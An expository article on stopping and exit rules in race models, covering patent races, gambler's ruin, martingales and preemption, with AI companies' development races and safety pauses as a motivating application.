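# Stopping rules and exit in AI development races

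## What a race model is and what counts as leaving the race

A race model is a mathematical description of competitors who spend resources over time to reach a goal before their rivals do, or to stay ahead of them. Economists wrote the classic versions in 1979 and 1980 to study firms chasing the same patent. Others have since used the same tools to study arms build-ups between states and competition between companies developing artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these races end because somebody wins. If competitors can also leave, the modeller needs an exit rule, also called a stopping rule, which specifies when a competitor gives up for good, given everything that has happened so far. The choice of rule can change who wins, how long the race lasts, how much the competitors spend and how likely they are to cause a disaster on the way. The subject is now discussed outside academic journals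 too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work could catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*).

### The parts of a race

A race model needs at least two competitors, a measure of progress, the cost of that progress, a prize, and a description of what each competitor can see of the others. In Doraszelski's (2003) *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, the first firm to make a discovery gets a patent, and its rival gets nothing, or a smaller payoff if it can imitate the discovery.

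Take two firms, A and B, after a patent worth 100 (in millions of dollars, say; all the numbers here are invented). Each can work slowly, at a cost of 5 a year, or fast, at 12 a year. Slow work gives a success rate of 0.1 a year and fast work a rate of 0.2. The success rate is the probability per unit of time that a firm makes the discovery now, given that nobody has made it yet. Both firms pay until one of them succeeds, and neither discounts the future. If both work fast, a discovery arrives at a combined rate of 0.4 a year, so the race lasts 2.5 years on average and each firm wins half the time. Firm A's expected profit is

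$$\frac{100\,h_A - c_A}{h_A + h_B},$$

where $h$ is a firm's success rate and $c$ its yearly cost. The top line is what A expects to gain in each year of racing, and dividing by the combined rate multiplies that gain by the average number of years.

| Expected profit (A, B) | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A slow | 25, 25 | 16.7, 26.7 |
| A fast | 26.7, 16.7 | 20, 20 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by working fast, and the same goes for B. Both working fast is therefore the equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone. Both would earn more if both worked slowly, 25 each, but either could then get 26.7 by speeding up. In equilibrium their combined spending averages 60 for a prize of 100. Economists call that share, 60 per cent, the rent dissipation.

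### Why the first models give nobody a reason to quit

In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm makes a single payment at the start, which determines its success rate $h$, and then waits. Ignoring rivals, its probability of having made the discovery by date $t$ is $1 - e^{-ht}$ (the exponential distribution). Its chance of coming first is its rate divided by the sum of all firms' rates. *Optimal Sequential Contests*, a 2018 paper on games in which rivals invest in turn, points out that when the rate is proportional to spending and the firms are patient, this is the same game as a Tullock contest, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

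A firm saves nothing by quitting Loury's race, because it has already spent the money. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated the model so that firms pay a running cost until the first discovery, as A and B do above. With this change, an extra rival makes each firm spend more, whereas in Loury's version it makes each spend less. A firm that leaves now saves money, but it still has no reason to leave.

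This follows from a property of the exponential distribution called memorylessness. A firm's chance of success depends only on what it spends now. After two or twenty years without success, A's expected profit from carrying on is still 20, as it was on the first day, so any reason to quit would have been a reason not to start. Memorylessness is therefore a poor starting point for studying exit. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, an early critique, argues that with such technologies the patent game is not a race at all, "because no firm can ever pull ahead". Gilbert (2006), surveying the field in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, grants that memorylessness is convenient and may be a fair approximation in some industries.

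Exit is only meaningful in a race model that tracks progress, which modellers commonly do in two ways. The first is to divide the project into stages. *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, by Hussain, gives the example of the four-stage race that the drug company Eli Lilly organised in the 1970s to make synthetic human insulin. The second is to let past work raise the current chance of success. Doraszelski writes the success rate as $h = \lambda u + \gamma z^{\psi}$, where $u$ is current effort, $z$ is the firm's accumulated knowledge, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much each counts, and $\psi$ determines whether additional knowledge brings rising or falling returns. When $\gamma$ is zero, the model reduces to the memoryless race.

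Dividing the race between A and B into stages can lead one of them to leave. Suppose the discovery now takes two successive breakthroughs and the prize rises to 150, while the costs and rates stay the same. If B makes the first breakthrough, A has suffered a loss (here, a round won by the rival) and must draw level before it can win. Being level with one breakthrough to go is worth 45 to each firm, since both would then work fast. Slow work gives A a 0.1 chance a year of reaching that position, which is worth 4.5 a year but costs 5. Fast work is worth 9 a year and costs 12. Neither pace covers its cost, so A does best to leave. B then has no rival, so it slows down and expects 100 from the rest of the project. This makes the contest for the first breakthrough identical to the one in the table.

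Economists call it preemption when a lead drives the rival out in this way, and it is more fragile than it looks from the arithmetic. In a memoryless race, A could not have had this reason to leave.

### Four things called stopping

In mathematics, the moment a competitor leaves is a stopping time if whether it has left by any given date depends only on what it has seen up to that date. "Leave as soon as the rival is two steps ahead" meets this condition, but "leave a year before the rival wins" does not, because nobody knows in advance when the rival will win. A stopping rule can also be random (a probabilistic exit), such as "after each loss, leave with probability 0.3", provided that the competitor makes the random draws as the race unfolds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives its firms randomised rules of this kind, one for every possible history of the race.

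The definition covers several quite different decisions, and writers on AI tend to use one word for all of them.

A's departure after B's breakthrough is *leaving after losses*. The trigger is the rival's progress, so it is the laggard who goes.

*Leaving because the project looks hopeless* can happen whether or not a firm is behind. In 1989 two scientists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced energy by fusion at room temperature. Most attempts to repeat the experiment failed, and, as Hussain recounts, research into cold fusion tapered off. The failures discouraged every laboratory at once because they were evidence about the project itself. In the one-breakthrough race, A may likewise be unsure that the discovery is possible. Slow work brings in an expected 10 a year if it is possible and nothing if it isn't, and costs 5 a year, so A should leave once it thinks the probability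 is below one half. In Hussain's model, firms cut their spending as they lose faith but never leave entirely, because staying in has no fixed cost; adding a fixed running cost produces a definite exit date.

A firm may also *stop because the technology is dangerous*. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. A firm that stops for this reason may well be winning. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm pushes its technology forward until it stops for good. The disaster hazard is the probability per unit of time of an event that ends all firms' profits, and it rises or stays the same as the leading technology advances. A firm whose rival has stopped should stop too once the hazard exceeds the proportional gain in profit from continuing. For example,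 it should stop if another month of work would raise profits by 2 per cent but carry a 3 per cent chance of losing everything. A firm that stops continues to earn from the technology it has built, unlike a firm that leaves a patent race.

*Pausing* means stopping with the option to resume, and strictly speaking it isn't exit. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from zero to full at every moment. In their model, the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a steadily rising safety threshold, so a pause doesn't remove the danger immediately. If the leader is six months of full-speed work above the threshold, and the threshold rises at half that speed, both firms must pause for a year before the danger disappears. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing the technology and ends when the last firm stops. Which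 model is closer to real AI systems is an open question, and the case for a short pause depends heavily on the answer. If the leader pauses alone, the follower overtakes it after about twelve months in the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on AI agreements.

### What an exit rule can change

Five outcomes are worth tracking: who wins, how long the race lasts, how much the competitors spend, how far apart they are at the end, and whether there is a disaster. In the two-breakthrough race with exit, whoever makes the first breakthrough always wins. The race lasts 12.5 years on average, with 2.5 years for the first breakthrough and 10 for the second, which the winner pursues slowly and alone. The firms spend 110 for a prize of 150, and the winner finishes with two breakthroughs and the loser with none. If both firms had worked fast to the end, the race would have lasted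 6.25 years, they would have spent the whole 150, and the firm that fell behind would have come back to win a quarter of the time. Averages can mislead here, so it is better to report the distribution of outcomes. For example, a second breakthrough that takes ten years on average will take more than 23 years one time in ten.

Disaster needs more care than the other parts of a race model, because it matters who bears it. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) could take safe or unsafe actions in each round, and the risk of a setback was 60 per cent multiplied by the share of their actions that were unsafe. The setback wiped out a player's earnings, but only a winner could suffer it, so a player who dropped back faced no such risk. If a disaster would end everyone's profits, a firm that stops is still exposed to whatever its rival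 does next. The modeller also chooses the size of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed and finds that racing is 69 percentage points more dangerous than coordination. With a starting figure of 25 per cent, the difference is 21 points. The same paper reports that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

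### Research races and arms races

The loser of a research race is out of pocket and that is the end of it, so a competitor can always cap its losses by leaving. The loser of an arms race has to live next to an armed rival. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) imagines military leaders who accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of weaponised AI because they put the chance of losing a war without it at 99 per cent. The final gap matters in such a contest in a way that it doesn't for a patent. In the "war of investment" in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021), which the paper offers as a model of Cold War defence spending, the winner's benefit grows with the difference between the two sides' capital. (It is a relative of the war of attrition, where each side pays to stay in and the last to leave takes the prize.)

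This can reverse the decision to quit. Suppose A is again one breakthrough behind, but would now lose 20 if B won, on top of whatever it has spent. Leaving is worth minus 20, because B would then certainly win. Drawing level is worth 35, which is 55 better. Slow work gives A a 0.1 chance a year of drawing level, which is worth 5.5 a year, and A spends 5 a year on it. A stays in because leaving now brings a loss, even though its chances are the same as before.

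States also have more trouble checking that the other side has stopped. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), on a race to superintelligence, treats many arms races as trust dilemmas, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. But it notes that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may reveal military secrets, and a state might prefer the expense of racing.

AI companies fall somewhere between the two cases. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that stops still earns something, but it earns less with every advance its rival makes. A patent-race model that gives the quitter nothing will therefore either overstate or understate the incentive to stop. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their models may also fit competition between the United States and China.

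### Questions to ask of any exit rule

Anyone writing an exit rule, or judging a model that contains one, should ask what triggers the exit, who sees it, whether the competitor can undo it, and whether the competitor would want to follow the rule once the exit is triggered.

The trigger in a stopping rule largely determines which competitors leave the race. A rule based on lost rounds removes laggards, one based on repeated failure may remove everyone, and one based on danger applies first to the leader, whose technology sets the level of risk. The competitor must also be able to observe the trigger, which is fairly easy for a lost round but much harder for a disaster hazard.

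Whether a firm's exit is visible matters because rivals respond to it. Once B knows that A has left, it saves 7 a year by slowing down. Until then, it keeps spending as if A were still racing. Visibility matters more when a disaster would harm both firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a detection lag, and when the lag is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

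If a firm can resume at any time, it risks less by stopping than if the stop were final, but its rival has less reason to believe that the stop will last.

The last question is the one modellers most often skip. In the demanding sense of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh use, no firm can gain by departing from its strategy after any history, including those the firms never expected to reach. Firm A may announce on the first day that it will never quit, hoping to frighten B off. But if A falls one breakthrough behind and would lose nothing by quitting except its costs, it would do better to quit, so its announced strategy fails the test. The same test applies to random exit. A firm will choose to leave with probability 0.3 after a loss only if leaving and staying are worth exactly the same to it at that point. Otherwise the 0.3 is an assumption about how firms behave, and the modeller has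 to defend it.

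## Choosing an exit rule and working out what it does

An exit rule's effect is easiest to see when everything else is held fixed. Suppose two firms race in rounds. The stronger firm wins each round with probability 0.6 and the weaker firm with probability 0.4, regardless of earlier results, and each firm pays one unit per round. A loss is a round won by the rival. The race has no finish line and continues until one firm leaves, when the other takes the prize. Both firms follow the same exit rule and keep their effort constant throughout the race.

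Real firms change their effort, but a modeller who wants to isolate the exit rule's effect must first hold effort fixed. The modeller can then compare exit rules by how often the stronger firm wins, how many rounds that takes, and how often the race drags on.

### Leaving when three rounds behind

Suppose a firm leaves once it has lost three more rounds than it has won. This is the gambler's ruin problem, which dates from the 1650s. Two players each stake a coin on every round until one has none left. In this race each firm starts with three coins and hands one over after each loss.

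Let $w_k$ be the stronger firm's probability of winning the race when it holds $k$ coins, so that $w_0 = 0$ and $w_6 = 1$. After one more round it holds $k+1$ coins with probability $p = 0.6$, or $k-1$ with probability $q = 0.4$. Therefore

$$w_k = p\,w_{k+1} + q\,w_{k-1}.$$

Since $p + q = 1$, the same equation can take the form used in LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin*, an online textbook chapter:

$$w_{k+1} - w_k = \frac{q}{p}\,(w_k - w_{k-1}).$$

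Each extra coin adds two thirds as much to the firm's chances as the coin before it. The six steps from no coins to six coins are therefore in the proportions 243, 162, 108, 72, 48 and 32, which add up to 665. The stronger firm starts with the first three steps behind it, so it wins with probability 513/665, or 77.1 per cent. If both firms leave when $n$ rounds behind, the general formula is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (q/p)^n}.$$

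The mean length follows from the stronger firm's lead, which grows by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round on average. The lead finishes at plus 3 with probability 0.771 and at minus 3 with probability 0.229, so the average final lead is 1.63. The mean length is therefore 1.63/0.2 = 8.1 rounds. Lehman, Leighton and Meyer get the same figure in *Gambler's Ruin* with an equation for the expected number of rounds left from each position.

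When firms fall further behind before leaving, the stronger firm wins more often but the race lasts longer. If a firm leaves when it is one round behind, the race lasts one round and the stronger firm wins 60 per cent of the time. If it leaves at two behind, the stronger firm wins 69.2 per cent of the time and the race lasts 3.8 rounds on average. These figures rise to 88.4 per cent and 19.2 rounds at five behind, and 98.3 per cent and 48.3 rounds at ten behind.

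Leaving at a fixed deficit takes the fewest rounds, on average, of any rule that is at least as accurate. It is equivalent to a statistical test that Abraham Wald devised for quality control in factories, where an inspector checks items one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved the test optimal in this sense. In this race, any rule under which the stronger firm wins at least 77.1 per cent of the time, whichever firm that is, needs at least 8.1 rounds on average.

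The firms may also differ in patience. If the stronger firm still leaves at three behind but the weaker one holds out until it is six behind, the stronger firm's chance of winning falls to 72.2 per cent. Against an opponent that never leaves, the equivalent of what LibreTexts calls an "infinitely rich" adversary, the stronger firm eventually gives up with probability $(2/3)^3$, or 29.6 per cent, and otherwise the race never ends. If two firms are equally strong and only one has an exit rule, that firm is certain to leave eventually.

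### Counting losses instead of the gap

A simpler rule is to leave after three losses in all. Players of tennis, table tennis and fighting games such as *Street Fighter* will recognise the format, which *First to reach n game* (2025) analyses as the "first to reach n wins" rule. The stronger firm can win by three rounds to nil, to one or to two. In a 3–1 result the weaker firm's single win can fall in any of the first three rounds, and in a 3–2 result its two wins can fall among the first four rounds in six ways. The probability is

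$$0.6^3\,(1 + 3\times 0.4 + 6\times 0.4^2) = 0.216 \times 3.16 = 0.683.$$

The race takes three rounds with probability 0.280, four with probability 0.374 and five with probability 0.346, an average of 4.1 rounds. It cannot go beyond five, because the firms can take at most four losses between them before one takes its third.

This race is short, so the firms spend little, but the rule doesn't count the rounds a firm has won. A firm that has won two rounds and lost three must leave, although it is only one behind. Allowing more losses doesn't fix this. If the firms leave after six losses in total, the race takes 9.0 rounds and the stronger firm wins 75.3 per cent of the time, which is slower and less reliable than leaving when three behind.

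A third possibility is to leave after three losses in a row. Suppose first that only the stronger firm's winning streaks could end the race. *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (2026), which needs the same calculation for a different purpose, proves that the number of failures before $k$ successes in a row has a geometric distribution with parameter $p^k$. This is because each failure resets the count to zero, and the chance of then getting $k$ successes before the next failure is always $p^k$. With $p = 0.6$ and $k = 3$ that chance is 0.216, so the firm fails 0.784/0.216 = 3.63 times on average before its streak. It fails in 40 per cent of rounds, so the average wait is 3.63/0.4 = 9.1 rounds. The same steps give 24.4 rounds for the weaker firm.

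Now let one race follow another without a break. When one firm completes a streak of three, the other's count is at zero anyway, so starting a new race disturbs neither count. The stronger firm therefore wins a race every 9.1 rounds on average and the weaker firm wins one every 24.4. Races end at a combined rate of 1/9.1 + 1/24.4 = 0.151 a round, or one every 6.6 rounds, and the stronger firm's share of them is 0.110/0.151, which is 72.9 per cent. A formula in *FPC-BI* (2019), a paper on how computers in a network reach agreement, confirms the share:

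$$\frac{p^{2}(1-q^3)}{p^{2}+q^{2}-p^{2}q^{2}} = \frac{0.337}{0.462} = 0.729.$$

The weakness of this rule is that one lucky round cancels a bad record. A firm that repeatedly loses two rounds and then wins one is four rounds behind after twelve, but it is still racing.

### Leaving by chance after a loss

Under probabilistic exit in its plainest form, a firm that has just lost a round leaves with probability $h$. (In the patent race $h$ stood for a success rate; here it is an exit probability.) Every round has exactly one loser, so every round ends the race with probability $h$, whoever lost it. The length of the race is geometric, with mean $1/h$. The probability that the race ends in round $n$ with the stronger firm as winner is

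$$(1-h)^{n-1}\times h \times 0.6.$$

The product of the first two factors is the probability that the race ends in round $n$. These probabilities add up to 1 over all values of $n$, which leaves 0.6. The stronger firm therefore wins 60 per cent of the time whether $h$ is 0.5 and the race lasts two rounds on average, or $h$ is 0.01 and it lasts a hundred.

This is because the last round alone decides the winner. Whether the race stops in a given round doesn't depend on who won that round or any earlier one, so the stronger firm wins the last round 60 per cent of the time, as it does any other round. A firm that loses a round is exactly as likely to leave whether it was 20–5 up or 5–20 down.

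With $h$ set at 0.123, races under chance exit last 8.1 rounds on average, the same as when a firm leaves once it is three behind, so the two firms' combined spending also averages 16.3 units under both rules. The stronger firm wins 60 per cent of races under chance exit and 77.1 per cent under the deficit rule. A single round, costing two units, would pick the stronger firm as often as chance exit does. Chance exit can also look perverse, because the firm that leaves has won more rounds than its rival in 21 per cent of races, a figure found by adding up the probabilities of all the possible scores.

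The 60 per cent does depend on both firms having the same $h$. If the stronger firm leaves with probability $h_S$ after a loss and the weaker firm with probability $h_W$, a round ends the race in the stronger firm's favour with probability $0.6\,h_W$ and in the weaker firm's favour with probability $0.4\,h_S$. The stronger firm's chance of winning the race is then

$$\frac{0.6\,h_W}{0.6\,h_W + 0.4\,h_S}.$$

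With $h_S = 0.1$ and $h_W = 0.2$, the stronger firm wins 75 per cent of the time. If the two values are swapped, it wins only 43 per cent of the time, so the weaker but more stubborn firm becomes the favourite. A modeller who gives both firms the same exit probability assumes, perhaps without noticing, that they are equally stubborn.

### Letting the exit probability rise with the deficit

A compromise is to keep exit random but make its probability depend on the score. Suppose that after a loss a firm leaves with probability 1/3 if it is now one round behind, 2/3 if two behind, and 1 if three behind. A firm that is still level or ahead after a loss stays.

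Write $w_d$ for the stronger firm's chance of winning when its lead is $d$ rounds. Starting level,

$$w_0 = 0.6\left(\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 w_1\right) + 0.4\left(\tfrac23 w_{-1}\right).$$

The first bracket covers a round that the stronger firm wins, after which its rival either leaves or carries on one behind. The second covers a round that it loses. Applying the same reasoning to the other scores gives

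$$w_1 = 0.6\left(\tfrac23 + \tfrac13 w_2\right) + 0.4\,w_0, \qquad w_2 = 0.6 + 0.4\,w_1,$$

$$w_{-1} = 0.4\left(\tfrac13 w_{-2}\right) + 0.6\,w_0, \qquad w_{-2} = 0.6\,w_{-1}.$$

Eliminating $w_2$ and $w_{-2}$ leaves $w_1 = 0.565 + 0.435\,w_0$ and $w_{-1} = 0.652\,w_0$. Putting these into the first equation gives $w_0 = 0.653$. The same equations, with one round added at each step and no credit for winning, give a mean length of 2.8 rounds.

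Chance exit with a constant $h$ would have given 60 per cent in the same 2.8 rounds, so tying the probability to the score adds about five percentage points. The improvement is modest because a third of these races end after one round, which gives little information about which firm is stronger. The fixed rule of leaving when two behind takes a round longer and raises the figure to 69.2 per cent.

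The exit probabilities 1/3, 2/3 and 1, for being one, two and three behind, are only one choice. With 0, 0 and 1, the rule is to leave when three behind. A modeller can choose a rule between these two by keeping the exit probability low at small deficits and raising it steeply near the limit, and can then state exactly how much randomness the model contains.

### How often the race drags on

Two rules with the same mean length can differ in how often they produce a very long race. Under the three-behind rule, the stronger firm is one ahead after the first round with probability 0.6 and one behind with probability 0.4. The race ends within the next two rounds only if the leader wins both, which has probability 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.28. If the race continues, the stronger firm is again one ahead with probability 0.6 and one behind with probability 0.4, so the race has the same chance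 of ending in each later pair of rounds it reaches. The chance of outlasting 20 rounds is therefore $0.72^9$, or 5.2 per cent. Under chance exit with $h = 0.123$ it is $0.877^{20}$, or 7.2 per cent.

| Exit rule | Stronger firm wins | Mean rounds | Chance of more than 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three behind | 77.1% | 8.1 | 5.2% |
| Three losses in all | 68.3% | 4.1 | none |
| Three losses in a row | 72.9% | 6.6 | 1.5% |
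| Chance exit, $h$ = 0.123 | 60.0% | 8.1 | 7.2% |
| Exit probability rising with the deficit | 65.3% | 2.8 | about 0.01% |

The difference between the two 8.1-round rules widens in longer races. The chance of a race passing 40 rounds is 0.2 per cent under the three-behind rule and 0.5 per cent under chance exit.

Long races matter most for spending. Suppose the prize is worth 20 units. If each firm leaves when it is three behind, their combined spending averages 16.3 units, a rent dissipation of 81 per cent. But 27 per cent of these races last more than ten rounds, and in each of those the two firms together spend more than the prize is worth.

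The rules also differ in whether the length of a race depends on how well matched the firms are. If a firm exits when it is three rounds behind, a race between equal firms lasts 9 rounds on average, but only 3.7 if one firm wins 90 per cent of rounds. Under chance exit the average is 8.1 in both cases, so a constant $h$ won't suit a modeller who expects close races to last longer than one-sided ones.

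### What an exit rule cannot change

So far, the choice of exit rule has changed who wins. However, an exit rule often cannot change the average gain from a fair bet.

A game is fair in the mathematical sense, and the player's fortune is a martingale, if at every point the expected fortune after the next round, given everything that has happened so far, equals the current fortune. By the optional stopping theorem, a player who leaves at a stopping time has, on average, the fortune they started with. Sheffield (2019), in *Martingales and the optional stopping theorem*, counts leaving when the fortune reaches 17 for the ninth time as a stopping time, but not leaving at the highest point of the first hundred rounds.

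The theorem also needs a limit on how far things can go. LaLonde (2013), in *The Martingale Stopping Theorem*, proves it under any one of three conditions:

- there is a round by which the player is certain to have stopped;
- the player is certain to stop eventually, and the fortune stays within fixed limits for as long as play lasts;
- the average number of rounds is finite, and no single round can change the fortune by more than a fixed amount.

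Leaving after a total of three losses meets the first condition, since the race always ends within five rounds. Chance exit meets the third, since the race lasts $1/h$ rounds on average and each round moves the score by one. The remaining rules in the table also meet the third condition.

Suppose two equally strong firms race, and the loser of each round pays the winner one unit, with no other costs. Firm A leaves when it is one unit down, and firm B leaves when it is three down, so A finishes at minus 1 or plus 3. Each round is a fair bet, so A's average result must be zero, which means it loses 1 with probability 3/4 and gains 3 with probability 1/4. *Martingale Approach to Gambler's Ruin Problem for Correlated Random Walks* (Pozdnyakov, 2025) gives the general result for equal odds. A player reaches plus $a$ before minus $b$ with probability $b/(a+b)$. The game lasts $ab$ rounds on average,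 which is three rounds in this race.

If A holds out until it is three down and B leaves when one down, A gains 1 with probability 3/4 and loses 3 with probability 1/4, so its average gain is again zero. Lehman and colleagues give an extreme example of a gambler who has a million dollars and wants to win a hundred. The gambler succeeds more than 99.99 per cent of the time and otherwise loses the million.

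The exit rule does change the spread of the final gain. With equal odds and one unit at stake each round, the variance of the final gain equals the average number of rounds. It is 3 for firm A and 9 if both firms leave when three behind. A firm in a fair race can choose how much risk it takes, and whether that risk comes as frequent small losses or rare big ones, but leaving early or late doesn't change its average gain.

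### Where the result fails

**Uneven odds** are the usual case in a race. Suppose firm A leaves at minus 1 or plus 3. If it wins 60 per cent of rounds, it reaches plus 3 with probability 0.415 and gains 0.66 on average. If it wins only 40 per cent, it reaches plus 3 with probability 0.123 and loses 0.51 on average. Each round adds 0.2 on average in the first case and subtracts 0.2 in the second, so racing for longer increases the expected gain or loss. A firm with an edge should therefore stay in for longer than a firm at a disadvantage, which should leave quickly, at least while only the bet itself is at stake.

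The theorem still helps, provided that the modeller applies it to a quantity that is fair. One such quantity is the firm's score minus 0.2 for each round played. Its average stays at zero, so the average final score is 0.2 times the average length, which is the step that gave 8.1 rounds earlier. The other comes from an idea of Abraham de Moivre's, published in 1711. LibreTexts describes how he gave the players' coins unequal nominal values, each coin worth $q/p$ times the one before it, so that every round became fair in nominal terms. In modern notation, $(q/p)^{S}$ is a martingale, where $S$ is the stronger firm's lead. It starts at 1. With both firms leaving at three behind,

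$$1 = w\left(\tfrac23\right)^3 + (1-w)\left(\tfrac32\right)^3,$$

and solving for $w$ gives 77.1 per cent once more.

Small disadvantages matter more than intuition suggests when the race is long. Lehman and colleagues consider a gambler who starts with 500 dollars and bets one dollar at a time, trying to win 100. On a fair coin, the gambler succeeds with probability 5/6. On red at an American roulette wheel, where the chance of winning a round is 18 in 38, the steady drift toward loss overwhelms lucky streaks, and the probability of success is below 1 in 37,000 even with a larger starting stake.

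**Streaks** also break the result, though less obviously. Suppose the two firms are equally strong on average, but whoever won the last round wins the next one with probability 0.75, perhaps because one breakthrough helps with the next. Each round is even for a firm that knows nothing about past rounds, but a firm that knows them can do better than break even. By Pozdnyakov's formula, firm A reaches plus 3 before minus 1 with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4, and gains 1/3 of a unit on average. Leaving after a loss helps here because a loss makes another loss more likely. Streaks also shorten the race. If each firm leaves when it is three behind, the race lasts 5 rounds on average, compared with 9 if the rounds are independent.

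**Unlimited credit** is the remaining case. Suppose a firm bets on a fair coin and leaves only when it is one unit ahead. It is certain to reach that point eventually, so it gains 1 from a game in which the average gain should be zero. LaLonde traces the point to the mathematicians Peter Doyle and Laurie Snell, who observed that a player who can borrow without limit and play for as long as necessary must come out ahead. None of the three conditions holds, because the debt has no limit and the average number of rounds is infinite.

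Any limit on credit brings the expected gain back to zero. If the firm's backers cut it off at 1,000 down, it gains 1 with probability 1,000/1,001 and loses 1,000 otherwise. The same happens with a plan of doubling the stake after every loss until the first win. That plan takes only two rounds on average, but the bets can grow without limit. A player who can afford only ten losses in a row wins 1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and loses 1,023 otherwise. A model in which a laggard keeps raising its spending until it catches up therefore needs a budget limit. Without one, the laggard's expected gain will be one that no real firm could finance.

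### Reading the numbers as predictions

Numbers like these are useful for checking a simulation. If code that runs this race with exit at three behind doesn't return about 77 per cent, it contains a mistake. The numbers also let a modeller compare rules at equal length, as with chance exit at $h = 0.123$.

The main mistake is to treat these figures as forecasts of what firms would do. With a prize of 20 units, the weaker firm in the three-behind race wins 22.9 per cent of the time and spends 8.1 units on average, so it loses 3.6 by taking part and would do better to stay out unless the prize exceeded about 36. The stronger firm has good reason to spend more when its rival is two down and one loss from leaving, which would change the 0.6 chance of winning each round on which every figure rests. That chance might also change without any decision to spend more. *First to reach n game* includes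 a version in which each win makes the next one more likely.

Firms may also decline to follow any stopping rule. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, a firm that has not heard that its rival has stopped always does better to wait than to stop, whether its rule is fixed or random. The 77.1 per cent figure applies to two firms that have agreed to stop at random.

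## Checking whether a firm that is behind would really quit

The firms in the races above left when their rule required it. A firm that can change its mind leaves only if staying is worth less to it than leaving. The value of staying depends on what the rival will do next, and the rival is making the same calculation. A modeller can solve for both firms' choices by starting at the end of the race, where neither firm has later moves to consider, and working backward. In the races below, both firms know how many steps each has left, and the laggard is the firm with more steps left.

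### A short race, worked backward

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole, 1983) includes a model small enough to solve by hand. Two firms need a fixed number of steps to reach a discovery, and luck plays no part in their progress. In each round a firm takes zero, one or two steps, and learns its rival's choice only when the round is over. The first to finish gets the patent. If both finish in the same round, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

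Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 10, and two steps in a round cost 30. If each firm has one step left, a firm that takes one step would lose to a firm that takes two, so both take two, tie, and expect 50 − 30 = 20 each. The same happens if each has two steps left.

Now let the leader have one step left and the laggard two. If the laggard were sure to leave, the leader would save money by taking a single step, but then the laggard could hurry, tie and make a profit. If the laggard were sure to hurry, the leader would hurry too, and the laggard would lose 30. In equilibrium, therefore, both choose at random. For the laggard to be indifferent, hurrying must be worth zero, which requires the leader to take the single step with probability 0.6, since 0.6 × 50 = 30. Hurrying earns the leader 70 for certain, while a single step earns it 90 if the laggard has left and 40 if not, so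 the leader is indifferent when the laggard leaves with probability 0.6.

The laggard's exit probability of 0.6 follows from the prize and the costs, so it doesn't have to be assumed. Unexpectedly, doubling the prize to 200 raises that probability to 0.8. The leader then has more to lose from a tie, so it would hurry every time unless the laggard became more likely to leave. The four economists remark that a larger prize raises the laggard's average effort, but at this point in the race a larger prize lowers it.

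One stage earlier, the leader has two steps left and the laggard has three. If the laggard hurried while the leader took a single step, each would have one step left. But being level at that point is worth 20 and hurrying costs 30, so the laggard is certain to quit at once, even though one hurried round could have erased the lead. The leader then finishes one low-cost step at a time.

| Steps left (leader, laggard) | Leader's choice | Laggard's choice | Expected profit (leader, laggard) |
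|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | hurry | hurry | 20, 20 |
| 1, 2 | hurry with probability 0.4 | leave with probability 0.6, otherwise hurry | 70, 0 |
| 1, 3 | one step | leave | 90, 0 |
| 2, 2 | hurry | hurry | 20, 20 |
| 2, 3 | one step | leave | 80, 0 |

In the general result too, a firm two or more steps behind always leaves, and a firm one step behind may gamble on staying if the finish is near. The faster the firms learn of each other's moves, the smaller the gap a laggard will tolerate. If they learn twice as fast, the laggard competes only when it is half a step behind or less, and as the delay approaches zero, any lead drives it out.

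### Preemption and leapfrogging

Economists call this extreme case ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead. It depends on a race without luck, but real research projects stall or advance suddenly, so a firm that is slightly behind today may be ahead next month.

The objection holds for only one of two kinds of luck. In the first model of the 1983 paper, discovery is random. Each firm works at a fixed pace, its success rate rises with its experience, and a firm that stops cannot return. Suppose the discovery is worth 10 million dollars, research costs each firm 1 million a month, and each month of work adds 0.02 to a firm's monthly success rate. A firm working alone would take 8.9 months on average and expect a profit of about 1.1 million. Two firms that started together and never quit would take 6.3 months on average and expect to lose about 1.3 million each.

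If firm B starts a week after firm A and both carry on to the end, B makes the discovery first more than 48 per cent of the time. Yet in the only equilibrium, B never starts. Research becomes more profitable with experience, and after about six weeks it is profitable to continue even against an active rival. A reaches that point first and will never leave after it. B, still a week behind, would then lose money by staying, so it would have to quit. Since both firms can foresee this, B has no reason to pay for the earlier weeks of research.

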